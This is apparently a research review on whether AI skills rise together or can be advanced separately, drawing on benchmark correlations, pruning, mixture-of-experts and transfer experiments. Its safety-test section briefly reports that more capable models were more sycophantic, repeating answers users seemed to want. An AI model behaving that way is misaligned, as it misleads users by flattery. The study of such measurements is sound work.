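If developers are starting to specialise, the general component should weaken, and Krakauer argues that it has. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, the first component's share was 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for seven models from the following six months, and 64% for four models released from September 2024 onwards. The last period began with the arrival of reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer suggests that these models separated two kinds of skill, deep search for solutions and broad recall of knowledge.

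The figure for the last period is very weak evidence, because with four models and four tests Krakauer could not run a significance test. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random numbers. The two earlier periods, with seven models each, allow a better comparison. On five tests, the first component's share fell from 92% to 77%. Krakauer treats this as a real divergence between models, because a six-month period is too short for much of a trend over time.

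Other explanations are possible. The higher-share period lasted about a year and the lower-share period about six months, so the earlier models probably differed more in general level, which raises correlations. Some tests were also becoming too easy. Once all the leading models score above 90%, small chance differences determine their order, and the test no longer correlates much with others. No second component passed a significance test in any period.

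Krakauer also subtracts the general component and correlates the remaining scores. Most of the correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer concludes that models gain some skills at the expense of others. This conclusion is doubtful, because the subtraction alone would produce a similar result. The five tests have almost equal weights in the component, so each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model above its general level on one test has to be below it on another. If the remaining scores vary equally across the tests, their average correlation must be about −0.25, whatever the models are like. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science stay positively correlated after the subtraction, as do school arithmetic and simple programming, which suggests that the skills in each pair share something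 beyond the general level.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and what it leaves over

The best-known attempt to put general capability on one scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests. No model has taken all of them, so the index uses models that took several tests to work out how hard each test is relative to the others. It assumes that a model with capability *C* will get the following score on a benchmark with difficulty *D* and slope α:

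score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise beyond that point. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a 2026 forum essay, points out that the spacing of the points comes from the statistical model's assumptions, much as it does with IQ. A ten-point rise therefore may not represent the same gain in real ability everywhere on the scale.

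The single scale fits well because the benchmarks rank models similarly. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 among 17 benchmarks that share enough models for a comparison. The correlation is only slightly higher for two tests of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, than for tests of different kinds (0.79 against 0.68). These figures also depend on the range of models tested. One of the benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, which almost any test would rank in the same order.

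Epoch AI also analyzed a varied set of newer benchmarks, including vision tests and tasks for agents, and found that the first, general component captured only about half the variance. The second component was of borderline statistical significance. Tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work had positive weights on it, while tests of vision and very hard mathematics had negative weights. The five models that ranked highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

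This small component is some of the better evidence in the benchmark data that capabilities are partly separable. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models became unusually good at those tasks without becoming unusually good at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI regards this as modest evidence for the contingent world. However, the component measures only relative strength. Claude models also improved at mathematics, but less than one would expect from their general level.

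Epoch AI's later analysis, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), found the same profile across most generations of Claude. The gap in mathematics may have been closing by May 2026, since two recent models had mathematics scores within one point of their general scores. The cause could be extra work on mathematics or transfer from programming.

### Uneven profiles

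People often describe AI models as "jagged", meaning they do very well on some tasks and badly on others that look no harder. Haznitrama and colleagues studied this with three tests that psychologists use on people. In the first, the test-taker finds the missing piece of an abstract pattern. In the second, they search boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes that can't contain one. In the third, they sort cards by a rule that changes without warning.

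When the tests used text, the best of the ten models, which dated from 2025, matched or beat the human volunteers. The models did much worse with images. On the harder version of the box search, several models scored close to zero when they had only pictures, even with a full record of their earlier moves, whereas people with the same record scored about 0.98 out of 1. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description that contained no new information. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on the easy version varied widely across three identical runs.

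Such results are evidence against the idea that capability is one quantity that rises evenly, but they are weaker evidence against bundling than they seem, because jaggedness usually refers to the strengths and weaknesses of a single model, while correlations measure how scores vary across models. If every model is worse with images than with text, but models that are better with text are also better with images, then every model is jagged and the correlation is still high. Across the ten models, the combined score on the three psychological tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of eleven standard benchmarks.

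Evidence that capabilities can be advanced separately would have to come from models with different patterns of strengths and weaknesses. In one possible example, Haznitrama and colleagues found that scores on the abstract patterns, when presented as images, had almost no correlation (0.09) with the average of the standard benchmarks, though with ten models or fewer this could easily be chance. Holm and colleagues describe another, a small model specialised in Danish that wrote the language well but failed the tests of knowledge and understanding. This shows that a model can write fluently without much knowledge, at least when it has only 1.1 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

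Epoch AI proposes testing this more directly by finding an unusual skill that no developer has trained for and checking whether it improves with general capability. If it did, transfer would be the natural explanation. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure that developers haven't trained for a given skill.

### Hazardous knowledge and safety tests

The same methods can show whether hazardous knowledge has risen along with general capability. Ren and colleagues gave each model a general capability score, based on the first principal component of twelve ordinary tests, and correlated it with the model's results on tests that researchers present as measures of safety. They scored every safety test so that a higher number meant a safer model. Measures of weaponisation risk correlated negatively with capability, which means that more capable models tended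 to have more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

Ren and colleagues were mainly concerned about "safetywashing", in which a company trains a larger model and presents its higher score on a safety test as progress on safety, even though the test mostly measures general capability. Among chat models, general capability had a correlation of 0.82 with a test of moral knowledge and 0.81 with a test of resistance to common misconceptions, both higher than the average correlation of 0.675 between two ordinary capability tests. In tests of how models behave, however, more capable models were more sycophantic, meaning that they more often repeated the answer a user seemed to want, and most measures of social bias were only weakly related to capability.

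The pattern suggests that knowledge of almost any subject, dangerous or not, rises with general capability, while a model's behaviour depends more on other choices in training. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on such a distinction without measuring each case. Even a single skill can look bundled or separate depending on how researchers score it. In one of their examples, two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy, correlated with accuracy at 0.96 and 0.20.

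The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and we can't tell from their scores how a model would do if its developer had filtered out the hazardous knowledge.

Newer general indexes provide little information about hazardous skills. The benchmarks behind the ECI include almost none on cybersecurity, so Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to produce a separate cyber index. Like the indexes for mathematics and software engineering, it can show whether a model is unusually strong in one field for its general level, or whether performance has jumped suddenly. But Epoch AI scales all these indexes to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so they can't show whether hacking skill has advanced faster or slower than other skills over the long term.

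## Small-network experiments on learning a narrow skill alone

Michaud and colleagues studied whether a network can learn a narrow skill from narrow data, and whether a developer can cut a narrow model out of a general one. They used artificial tasks whose structure they controlled completely, which allowed them to test directly whether a network can learn one skill without the others.

### A puzzle made of simpler puzzles

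The main puzzle uses strings of 68 bits (zeros and ones). The first four are control bits, which indicate what to do, and the other 64 are task bits. Each control bit stands for a simple task, which is to determine whether the sum of four particular task bits is odd or even. The network has to learn from examples which four bits belong to which task.

Suppose only the first control bit is on, and its task covers the bits in positions 3, 17, 40 and 58. If those bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the sum is 3 and the answer is "odd". In the composite task, all four control bits are on, and the network must determine whether the sum of all 16 relevant bits is odd or even. If the four groups add up to 3, 2, 0 and 1, the total is 6 and the answer is "even". A network that can already do the simple tasks can reach this answer more easily by combining their results, since two of the groups are odd and two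 odd numbers make an even total.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks, which differed only in their random starting weights, on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite one. Within two billion examples, 27 of the 40 learned the composite task, usually in the first 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on composite examples alone, and none learned the task within two billion. Only a fifth of the mixed data was composite, so the networks trained on composite examples alone saw far more of them than the networks that learned the task.

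The likely reason is the number of possibilities. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose 4. Training doesn't try each set in turn, but it does rely on small improvements for guidance, and in this puzzle a partly correct set is no better than guessing. A network that adds up 15 of the 16 right bits is correct exactly half the time, because the missing bit is as likely to be 1 as 0. With the simple tasks in the data, the network can do four much smaller searches and then combine the four answers.

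If this explanation is right, a second layer should help, because it can combine what the first layer computes. Networks with two hidden layers learned much faster than networks with one, and somewhat more reliably (27 of 40 against 19). Widening the single layer to give the network about as many weights as the two-layer network didn't help (16 of 40). But even the single-layer networks learned the composite task from mixed data more easily than the two-layer networks did from composite data alone, so combining stored answers can't be the whole explanation.

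The data that helped in this experiment consisted entirely of parts of the target task, so the result gives no reason to think that unrelated puzzles would have helped as well. It supports a limited form of bundling, in which a developer has to train a skill together with its prerequisites, which is a much smaller requirement than training on everything. How far this restricts selective advancement depends on how many prerequisites a useful skill shares with a hazardous one, and that can't be determined from such an artificial puzzle.

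### Whether other skills have prerequisites

An earlier theory treats skills as independent. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network's knowledge consists of discrete chunks, or "quanta", and that the network learns first the quanta that the training data requires most often. If the frequencies of the quanta follow a power law, with a few very common and many rare, average error falls smoothly even though the network learns each skill suddenly.

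If the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to 1/*p*, where *p* is the share of examples that use it, then training on that skill alone should teach it sooner, because *p* rises to 1. The composite puzzle is a counterexample, since raising its share from a fifth of the examples to all of them stopped every network from learning it. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) offers an alternative "domino" model, in which a network learns skills one after another. The model's predictions about how error falls with network size and training time seem closer to published results in some cases but clearly disagree with them in others.

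Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, combine frequency and dependence in one formula:

learning time ∝ κ / *p*

Here κ is how hard the skill is to learn given what the network can already do. For example, *x*⁸ is hard to learn to compute directly, but a network that can already square numbers only has to square three times in a row. Broad training lowers κ by teaching prerequisites, while narrow training raises *p*, and either effect may be larger.

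Minniti and colleagues tested this on puzzles with two levels. When the higher-level task appeared in the data only 1.1 times as often as its prerequisite, the networks learned the prerequisite first. When it appeared five times as often, they mostly learned the higher-level task first, by a direct route. A network can sometimes skip a prerequisite if the direct route is easy enough.

Missing steps can also be supplied without broad data. In another experiment, Minniti and colleagues trained a network to write numbers as English words from only 300 examples, and it got 84.9% of new numbers exactly right. When they added training targets for the intermediate steps, derived from a short program for the task, accuracy rose to 94.7%. Someone has to understand the task well enough to write that program, and this is rarely possible for the skills that make language models valuable.

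The difficulty of learning from hard examples alone is not peculiar to odd and even sums. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, proved a similar result for chains of reasoning that combine facts in a prompt with facts a model must remember. If a prompt says that John plays quarterback and the football game is on Sunday, a model can work out when John plays only if it remembers that quarterbacks play football. In the mathematical version, each remembered step is a fixed, hidden reordering π of a list of items, and each step in the prompt is a visible reordering σ. Starting from item *x*, the model has to compute

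*f*(σ, *x*) = σₖ(πₖ(… σ₁(π₁(*x*)) …))

The proof covers a broad class of learning methods that serves as a model of how neural networks train. If every example has the full *k* steps, such a method needs exponentially more examples or exponentially more computation as *k* grows. If the data also contains chains of 1, 2, 4 and more steps, a simplified transformer (the type of network behind language models) can learn the task with an amount of data that grows only as a power of *k*. The shorter chains don't have to come first, since mixing all the lengths together also works.

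### The same question in language models

Skills in language models depend on one another more loosely. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tracked 91 tasks during the pretraining of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Some tasks combined simpler ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires forming the gerund and then capitalising it. Different models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. The correlation was 0.87 even between a model trained largely on code and one trained largely on ordinary text.

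In 54 of 76 cases, the chained task emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases it emerged before one of its parts, and in three before both. The parts were therefore usually learned first, but learning them first was not strictly necessary. The order doesn't prove that one skill helped with another, because harder tasks would tend to come later anyway.

An experiment that changes the training is better evidence. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used biographies of fictional people so that no model could already know the facts. It separated two skills, recalling facts learned in training and using new facts given in a prompt. A composite question needs both. For example, a prompt might name a company's new chief editor and ask for the occupation of the editor's business partner, and the model would have to remember who the partner is.

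Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters on composite questions alone. It scored 90% on familiar question patterns but only 18% on questions involving a type of relationship missing from its training questions. A model fine-tuned on the two component skills scored 35% and 24%, respectively. Reinforcement learning on composite questions then nearly doubled the scores of the model that had learned the components, but it barely helped models that had reached similar scores through a small amount of composite training. Teaching only one of the components first didn't work well either.

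Unlike in the small networks, narrow training produced a skill in these models, but the skill didn't extend far beyond familiar cases. But all of the models had already had general pretraining, so the experiment shows the value of two particular component skills and provides little evidence about whether broad training is necessary.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) found that small language models that reliably performed every component of a task could still fail to improve under reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete correct answer and so never earned a reward. A modest amount of training on full solutions fixed this, and in the biography experiment 50 composite examples were enough for a clear improvement. A model could therefore have every component of a hazardous skill without having the skill itself, but somebody might be able to add what is missing with very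 little training.

### How skills spread across a network

Cutting a general model down to one skill would be simple if each skill had its own neurons, the processing units of a network. Pruning means deleting parts of a trained network. Michaud and colleagues scored each neuron by how much the average error on the wanted task changed when they removed it:

score = | error with the neuron − error without it |

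They deleted the neurons with the lowest scores first and then retrained the network briefly on the wanted task to repair the damage.

They applied this to networks that had learned two families of puzzles, each with three simple tasks and a composite, and tried to remove one composite while keeping the other. The families used different task bits, so a network could have kept them separate, but some neurons mattered for both, so retraining often restored part of the unwanted skill. The retraining was too short to teach a composite puzzle from scratch, so some of the original mechanism must have survived the pruning.

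Ordinary training gives a network no reason to keep its skills in separate places. Michaud and colleagues added one by training further on the wanted task with a group-sparsity penalty, also known as group lasso. If *w* stands for the weights and each group *g* contains the weights of one neuron, the training minimises

error + λ × Σ_g √(Σ_{i in g} *w*ᵢ²)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A neuron with weights of 3 and 4 adds 5 to the sum, for instance. The penalty pulls on small groups of weights as strongly as on large ones, so a neuron that does little for the wanted task tends to shrink to nothing. After this training, the researchers could delete more of the network, and they could no longer restore the unwanted composite at any level of pruning.

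### Pruning and distillation on real data

Another way to make a narrow model is distillation, which trains a small "student" network to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". These probabilities contain more information than the correct answer alone, because they include the probability the teacher assigned to each wrong answer.

Michaud and colleagues compared pruning a general network, distillation, and training from scratch on handwritten digits, with the even digits as the narrow task. Pruning needed the fewest examples to reach 97% accuracy. It could also reach that accuracy with smaller networks, while the other methods did not reliably do so with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

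They next tried to make small language models that predict Python code. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general model from Meta, and retrained it on Python. They also distilled new models from the larger Llama-3.1-8B and trained others from scratch. For a given size and accuracy, pruning needed much less Python data than either alternative. But the pruned models benefited from general pretraining, which the comparison doesn't count. Pruning is therefore useful to a company that already has a general model, but not to anyone who hopes to advance AI programming ability without building one.

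Choosing which parts to prune made surprisingly little difference in the end. Random pruning did more damage at first, but after moderate retraining the randomly pruned models performed about as well as the others. In one comparison, the carefully pruned model returned to the original model's error of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned one was at 1.301. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the model has no distinct set of "Python neurons", or at least none that their method can find.

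The method may also have pruned the wrong parts. Removing each part of a language model in turn to measure the effect would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects. Their estimates correlated well with the true values for neurons (0.80) but hardly at all (0.05) for the other parts they pruned, the dimensions of the channel that carries information between layers. They acknowledge that a more sophisticated method might separate skills better.

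A more serious gap is that the pruned language models were tested only on Python. They were small and good at Python, but they may have kept much of their other knowledge.

### Models built from separable parts

Later work on mixture-of-experts models partly fills this gap. In these models, many layers contain subnetworks called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of them. In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, Jha (2026) deleted half the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 256 experts per layer, and kept those most active on mostly programming data. The model's score on one set of Python problems was essentially unchanged, at 89.6% against 89.0%, and on another it fell from 77.2% to 72.8%. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 131% on general chat and by 2.1% on code.

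The damage therefore fell mostly outside programming. Deleting experts at random, by contrast, ruined the model, which seems to contradict the Llama result. One reason may be that experts are larger and more specialised than neurons. Another may be that Jha compared the methods without retraining, and targeted pruning also beat random pruning in Llama before retraining. The best way to choose experts differed between Qwen and a second model, Google's Gemma 4, so a developer would have to test the methods on each model.

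Higher perplexity doesn't prove that a model has lost knowledge. Jha found that a broken model can even score better on perplexity than an intact one. The aim was to make a smaller coding assistant, not to prevent people from retraining it in other subjects.

How far skills overlap also depends on how developers train the model. In a standard mixture-of-experts model, experts often specialise in superficial features such as prepositions or punctuation, which appear in texts on every subject. Methods such as FlexOlmo and BTX avoid this by sorting the training data into subjects and training separate experts on each, but developers have to choose the subjects in advance. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) lets groups of experts form without preset subjects. Its model has 128 experts per layer. During pretraining, the router picks a pool of experts for each document, and all the words in the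 document must use experts from that pool. Most documents stay on one subject, so experts that are used together come to specialise in subjects such as health or politics.

The table shows how many percentage points the models lost on average when Wang, Bhagia and Min kept only the experts most relevant to each subject in a broad knowledge test.

| Experts kept | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
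| 25% | about 10 | about 1 |
| 12.5% | about 15 | about 3 |

With all its experts, EMO performed about as well as the standard model, so making it modular did little to reduce performance. In a preliminary test, the researchers fine-tuned a group of 32 experts separately and put it back into the full model. The full model improved, though not as much as the group had on its own. This comes close to advancing one skill by itself, provided the model's other skills stayed the same.

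These results are most convincing for knowledge of particular subjects. Every group of experts still relies on parts of the network that all subjects share, and all the experts were trained together on broad data. The full EMO model solved only 12% of a set of school-level maths problems, so it is too weak to show whether a modular design could isolate advanced mathematics or programming, the skills most likely to depend on many others.

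## What training on code and mathematics does to other skills

Programming and mathematics are among the skills that AI developers train most heavily. If this training also improves unrelated skills, a developer who only wants a model to program better will get those improvements too. Controlled experiments can show how far the improvement spreads.

A transfer ratio expresses the result as one number:

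transfer ratio = gain on the untrained task / gain on the trained task

If maths training raises a model's maths score by 20 points and its programming score by 5, the ratio of the programming gain to the maths gain is 0.25. A ratio of 0 means the other skill did not change, and a negative ratio means it got worse. The ratio depends on the choice of tests, since a score near 0% or 100% has little room to move in one direction. It is also unreliable when the trained skill barely improves.

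### Code in pretraining

Many developers have believed that training on code makes a model better at reasoning in general. *To Code, or Not to Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models with 470 million parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens, with the share of code ranging from zero to 100%. The model trained on 25% code did best on reasoning tests in ordinary language, scoring 3.4% higher than the model trained on none. Scores on world knowledge fell as the share of code grew, by 3.4% with 25% code and by 31% with 75%. These are relative changes, so a 3.4% improvement on a score of 50 is 1.7 points.

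The order of training also mattered. A model trained first on code and then mostly on text did 8.8% better on the reasoning tests than a model that saw the same total amount of text alone. Aryabumi and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 2.8 billion parameters.

When the total amount of training is fixed, adding code means removing text, so a loss of knowledge could come from the missing text. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, separated the effect of adding code from the effect of removing text, using models with 374 million parameters. In one series they replaced text with code, and in the other they kept all 132 billion tokens of text and added code. In both series, more code improved arithmetic and the translation of sentences into a formal notation. In one test of this translation, the trend line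 for sentences with unfamiliar structures rose by about 15 points from no code to all code. But more code also worsened performance on some tests of general knowledge and language, such as turning active sentences into passive ones. This happened in both series, so the missing text does not explain all of the harm.

A larger experiment, reported in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on the idea that programs themselves teach reasoning. The researchers suspected that earlier studies had counted a lot of mixed material as code, such as web pages that explain a calculation in words alongside a few lines of program. They removed only standalone programs from the training data, kept the mixed material, and filled the gap with more of everything else. In a separate run, they removed the mathematics instead. The table shows some of the scores,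 in per cent, for their model with 5 billion parameters.

| Training data | Short programs (HumanEval) | Competition maths (MATH500) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 48.8 | 38.0 | 64.6 |
| Without standalone code | 25.0 | 45.4 | 63.1 |
| Without mathematics | 49.4 | 11.6 | 44.3 |

In this experiment the two skills look largely separate. Removing the mathematics cut the model's competition maths score by more than two-thirds and left its score on short programs unchanged. Removing the code halved the programming score, while competition maths improved, presumably because the model had more mathematics to learn from.

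The stronger claim that code harms difficult mathematics in general is less well supported. Zhao and colleagues report that including code lowered their main model's score on one set of olympiad problems by 47%, but code raised the score on the same problems in all four of the other models for which they give detailed scores. The MATH500 results are more consistent, with all four of those models doing better without code.

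Zhao and colleagues also improved a model's performance on difficult maths without increasing the amount of maths data. They replaced part of that data with long solutions that set out each step. The score on the MATH problems rose by 23% in relative terms, while programming fell by only about 1% and school maths by 6%. This comes close to advancing one skill selectively within a general model, at least between difficult maths and programming.

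There is also evidence that code and mathematics reinforce each other. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, compared 52 open models with known training data. They started from a standard formula for how a model's error falls with its number of parameters *N* and its number of training tokens *D*:

error = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*E* is the error that remains at any scale, and β determines how quickly more data reduces the rest. Hamidieh and colleagues let the effect of data depend on its subject. For one collection of training data, β on a programming test was 0.45 with all the data included and 0.18 without code. Ten times as much data would divide the reducible part of the error by about 2.8 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. Mathematics was also associated with faster improvement on programming tests, and the effect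 of code and mathematics together was larger than the sum of their separate effects.

However, the 52 models' training data differs in only a few ways, so the separate effects of code and mathematics are hard to estimate. Hamidieh and colleagues checked their estimates by training small models on mixtures predicted to help or hurt. The models trained on the mixtures predicted to help did better on all three target tests. But the best mixture for programming was rich in both code and mathematics, so this doesn't show that mathematics helped.

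Other pretraining results suggest caution about any general rule. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared models trained on data containing 25%, 35% and 45% code, and found that code had opposite effects on several tests in models of different sizes. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) varied only 30% of the training data, and found that training on examples of a task's own kind detectably affected performance on just 14 of 27 tasks. It also found that the types of task models learned most readily were not reliably the ones that helped most with programming.

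### Mathematics after pretraining

The effects of training on mathematics after pretraining can spread much further, depending on the method. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open base model with 14 billion parameters, on the same set of about 47,000 maths problems.

One copy learned by imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. A larger model wrote solutions, the researchers discarded those with wrong answers, and the copy learned to reproduce the rest word by word. Another copy learned by reinforcement learning, writing its own solutions and receiving a reward whenever the final answer was right. The table gives their scores in per cent and the transfer ratios calculated from them.

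| Test | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement | Ratio, imitation | Ratio, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 | | |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 | −0.35 | 0.42 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 | −0.13 | 0.10 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 | −1.33 | 0.24 |
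| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | −1.22 | 0.03 |

Reinforcement learning and imitation on the same maths problems produced almost the same gain in mathematics but had opposite effects on programming. Reinforcement learning raised the maths average by 26.1 points and the programming score by 10.9, a gain of about 0.42 programming points per maths point. Imitation raised the maths average by 22.1 points but lowered the programming score by 7.8, a loss of about 0.35 programming points per maths point.

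Huan and colleagues use a similar index, but they express each gain as a percentage of the starting score. Scores on a planning test rose from 10.7% to above 65% under both methods, so its large percentage gain dominates their average. By their index, the imitation model transferred well to other kinds of reasoning, even though it became worse at programming and medical questions.

The difference probably arises because imitation changes the model's existing behaviour more than reinforcement learning does. Reinforcement learning makes some of the model's own solutions more likely, while imitation makes it copy another model's choice of words, including many that don't affect whether the answer is right. Huan and colleagues compared the trained models' word choices with those the base model would have made. When the task was to write a resignation email, the base model ranked 14 of the reinforcement-trained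 model's tokens differently, against 158 for an imitation-trained model. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a long attempt at a maths problem.

Part of the damage may come specifically from copying long reasoning. A second imitation model, trained on solutions written without extended reasoning, kept nearly all of its common sense about time (66.1%). But it lost as much as the first model at following instructions, and its maths average rose only to 32.3%.

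Higher scores on these tests also don't always reflect greater skill. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model trained to generate mathematical counterexamples improved from 13% to 55% on MATH500 after the imitation stage, although its training included none of those problems. Much of that gain came from learning the expected answer format. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 65%, and the paper attributes the real transfer to that stage. A similar problem with answer format may explain why the base model's planning score was so low in the experiment by Huan and colleagues.

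### Six kinds of reasoning compared

Mathematics and programming may be unusual, because base models' training data already contains so much about both. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares them with other subjects using Guru, a collection of problems the researchers built covering mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, simulation (mostly predicting a program's output without running it) and questions about tables. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train copies of base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, each on 3,000 problems from a single subject.

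Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training problems came from another subject, but performance on logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the model trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning on almost any subject helps a model use what it learned in pretraining, but that the model needs direct practice on subjects it has rarely seen. Within mathematics and programming, training on other subjects raised scores on easy tests much more than on hard ones.

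Another of their results supports this explanation. They compared the 7-billion-parameter base model with a version trained on the full Guru collection, giving both many attempts at each problem from a difficult maths competition. At 64 attempts per problem, the base model had caught up. Training had made correct answers more frequent without enabling the model to solve more problems. But on a type of logic puzzle that was probably rare in pretraining, the trained model solved puzzles that the base model did not. The trained 32-billion-parameter model, however, stayed ahead on the maths competition at every number of attempts they tried.

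The same logic puzzle is an example of a skill that did not transfer from training in another domain. The 7-billion-parameter Guru model scored 39%, while two models from other groups, both trained mainly on mathematics, scored 1% or less. However, the puzzle gives partial credit, so scores this low may mean that those models often failed to answer in the required form.

Training on harder problems can confine the gains more narrowly to the skill being trained. Cheng and colleagues trained one model on maths problems of mixed difficulty and another mostly on hard ones. The hard problems raised the score on a difficult competition from 15.8% to 21.7%, but the model trained on them scored only 73.1% on short programs, compared with 82.3% for the model trained on the mixed set. On harder programming problems, the two models scored almost the same.

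A newer study, *Transferability for General Reasoning*, reached a different conclusion about which subjects improve only with direct training. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on one subject at a time from a similar list of six. Simulation did improve with training on other subjects, but the gain depended on the subject. Training on tables raised the simulation score by 14.6 points, whereas the same amount of training on mathematics raised it by only 5.0. Mathematics was among the subjects that helped the others least.

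Yang and colleagues also propose a way to predict transfer during training. The gradient of a task is the direction in which a small change to the network's weights would increase its error fastest, and each training step moves the weights the opposite way. If *g*ᵢ is the gradient for the subject in training, *g*ⱼ the gradient for another subject and η the size of the step, then

change in error on subject *j* ≈ −η (*g*ᵢ · *g*ⱼ)

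When the two gradients point in similar directions, the product in brackets is positive and practice in one subject reduces the error in the other. When they are at right angles, the step has almost no effect on the other subject. Yang and colleagues used this measure to choose subjects that would help the others, which improved average accuracy by up to 2.8 points over a method that considered only how much the model was learning from each subject. A developer could in principle use the same measure to avoid training that improves an unwanted skill. But it describes only one small step, and the gradients' directions change as the model learns.

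Results on mixed training suggest that a developer who wants a single skill gains little by training on that subject alone. Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained on all six subjects did about as well on each as a model that specialised in it, and sometimes better. The mixed model was trained on 18,000 problems, including all 3,000 used to train each specialist, so the comparison shows that adding other subjects did little harm, not that they could replace practice in the target subject. In *Falcon-H1R* (2026), by contrast, specialisation helped slightly. A model whose reinforcement learning covered only programming scored 70.8% on a programming test, compared with 67.1% for a mixture of programming and mathematics. Training on mathematics alone gave 68.6%, so most of the model's programming performance did not depend on practising programming at this stage.

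### General and hand-specialised programming systems

A developer can also specialise a system by designing how it works through problems. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares this approach with further training. OpenAI's general reasoning model, o1, had a rating of 1673 on CodeForces, a programming contest site. OpenAI then built a specialised version, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students.

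OpenAI specialised o1 in two steps. It first gave the model more reinforcement learning on programming problems, which raised its rating to 1807. Engineers then designed a procedure for using the model. The system split each olympiad problem into its subtasks, wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask, and ran them on test inputs it had generated. It grouped programs that gave the same outputs, scored the groups and submitted the most promising candidates. The full procedure raised the rating to 2214, so the hand-designed methods added about three times as many points as the extra training.

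An early version of the next general model, o3, then reached 2724 without any of these methods. With 50 submissions per problem, o3 scored 395.64 points on the olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal, whereas o1-ioi had scored 213 under the same limit. During training, o3 had developed its own way of checking solutions, sometimes writing a slow but simple program and comparing its outputs with those of the faster solution.

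The comparison between o3 and o1-ioi is not matched, although it is often taken as evidence that general systems beat specialised ones. OpenAI trained o3 with much more reinforcement learning, and the version that attempted the olympiad problems also had more recent data. The paper doesn't disclose how much of the additional training was on programming. A specialised system built on o3 might have done better still, just as o1-ioi did better than o1. The results do show that a contest-specific procedure gave a large advantage that lasted only until the next model. That gives companies a good reason to spend money on further training instead, particularly since o3 also outperformed o1 at fixing faults in real software.

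### Which kinds of training spread

Training seems to improve the widest range of other skills when it changes how a model uses knowledge it already has. If so, the subject of the practice problems should matter less than one would expect. Consistent with this, *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as reinforcement learning on mathematics did. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, from rewards for verifiably correct answers to open-ended writing. Much of what looks like transfer from mathematics may therefore be a general effect of reinforcement learning on a model that has already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code.

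Training that supplies missing knowledge or practice in an unfamiliar task has much narrower effects. A model that hasn't read standalone programs writes worse programs no matter how much mathematics it has read, and practice in mathematics does little to help with an unfamiliar puzzle. Training by imitation can also limit an improvement to the skill being trained, but if an unwanted skill declines as a result, useful skills may decline too.

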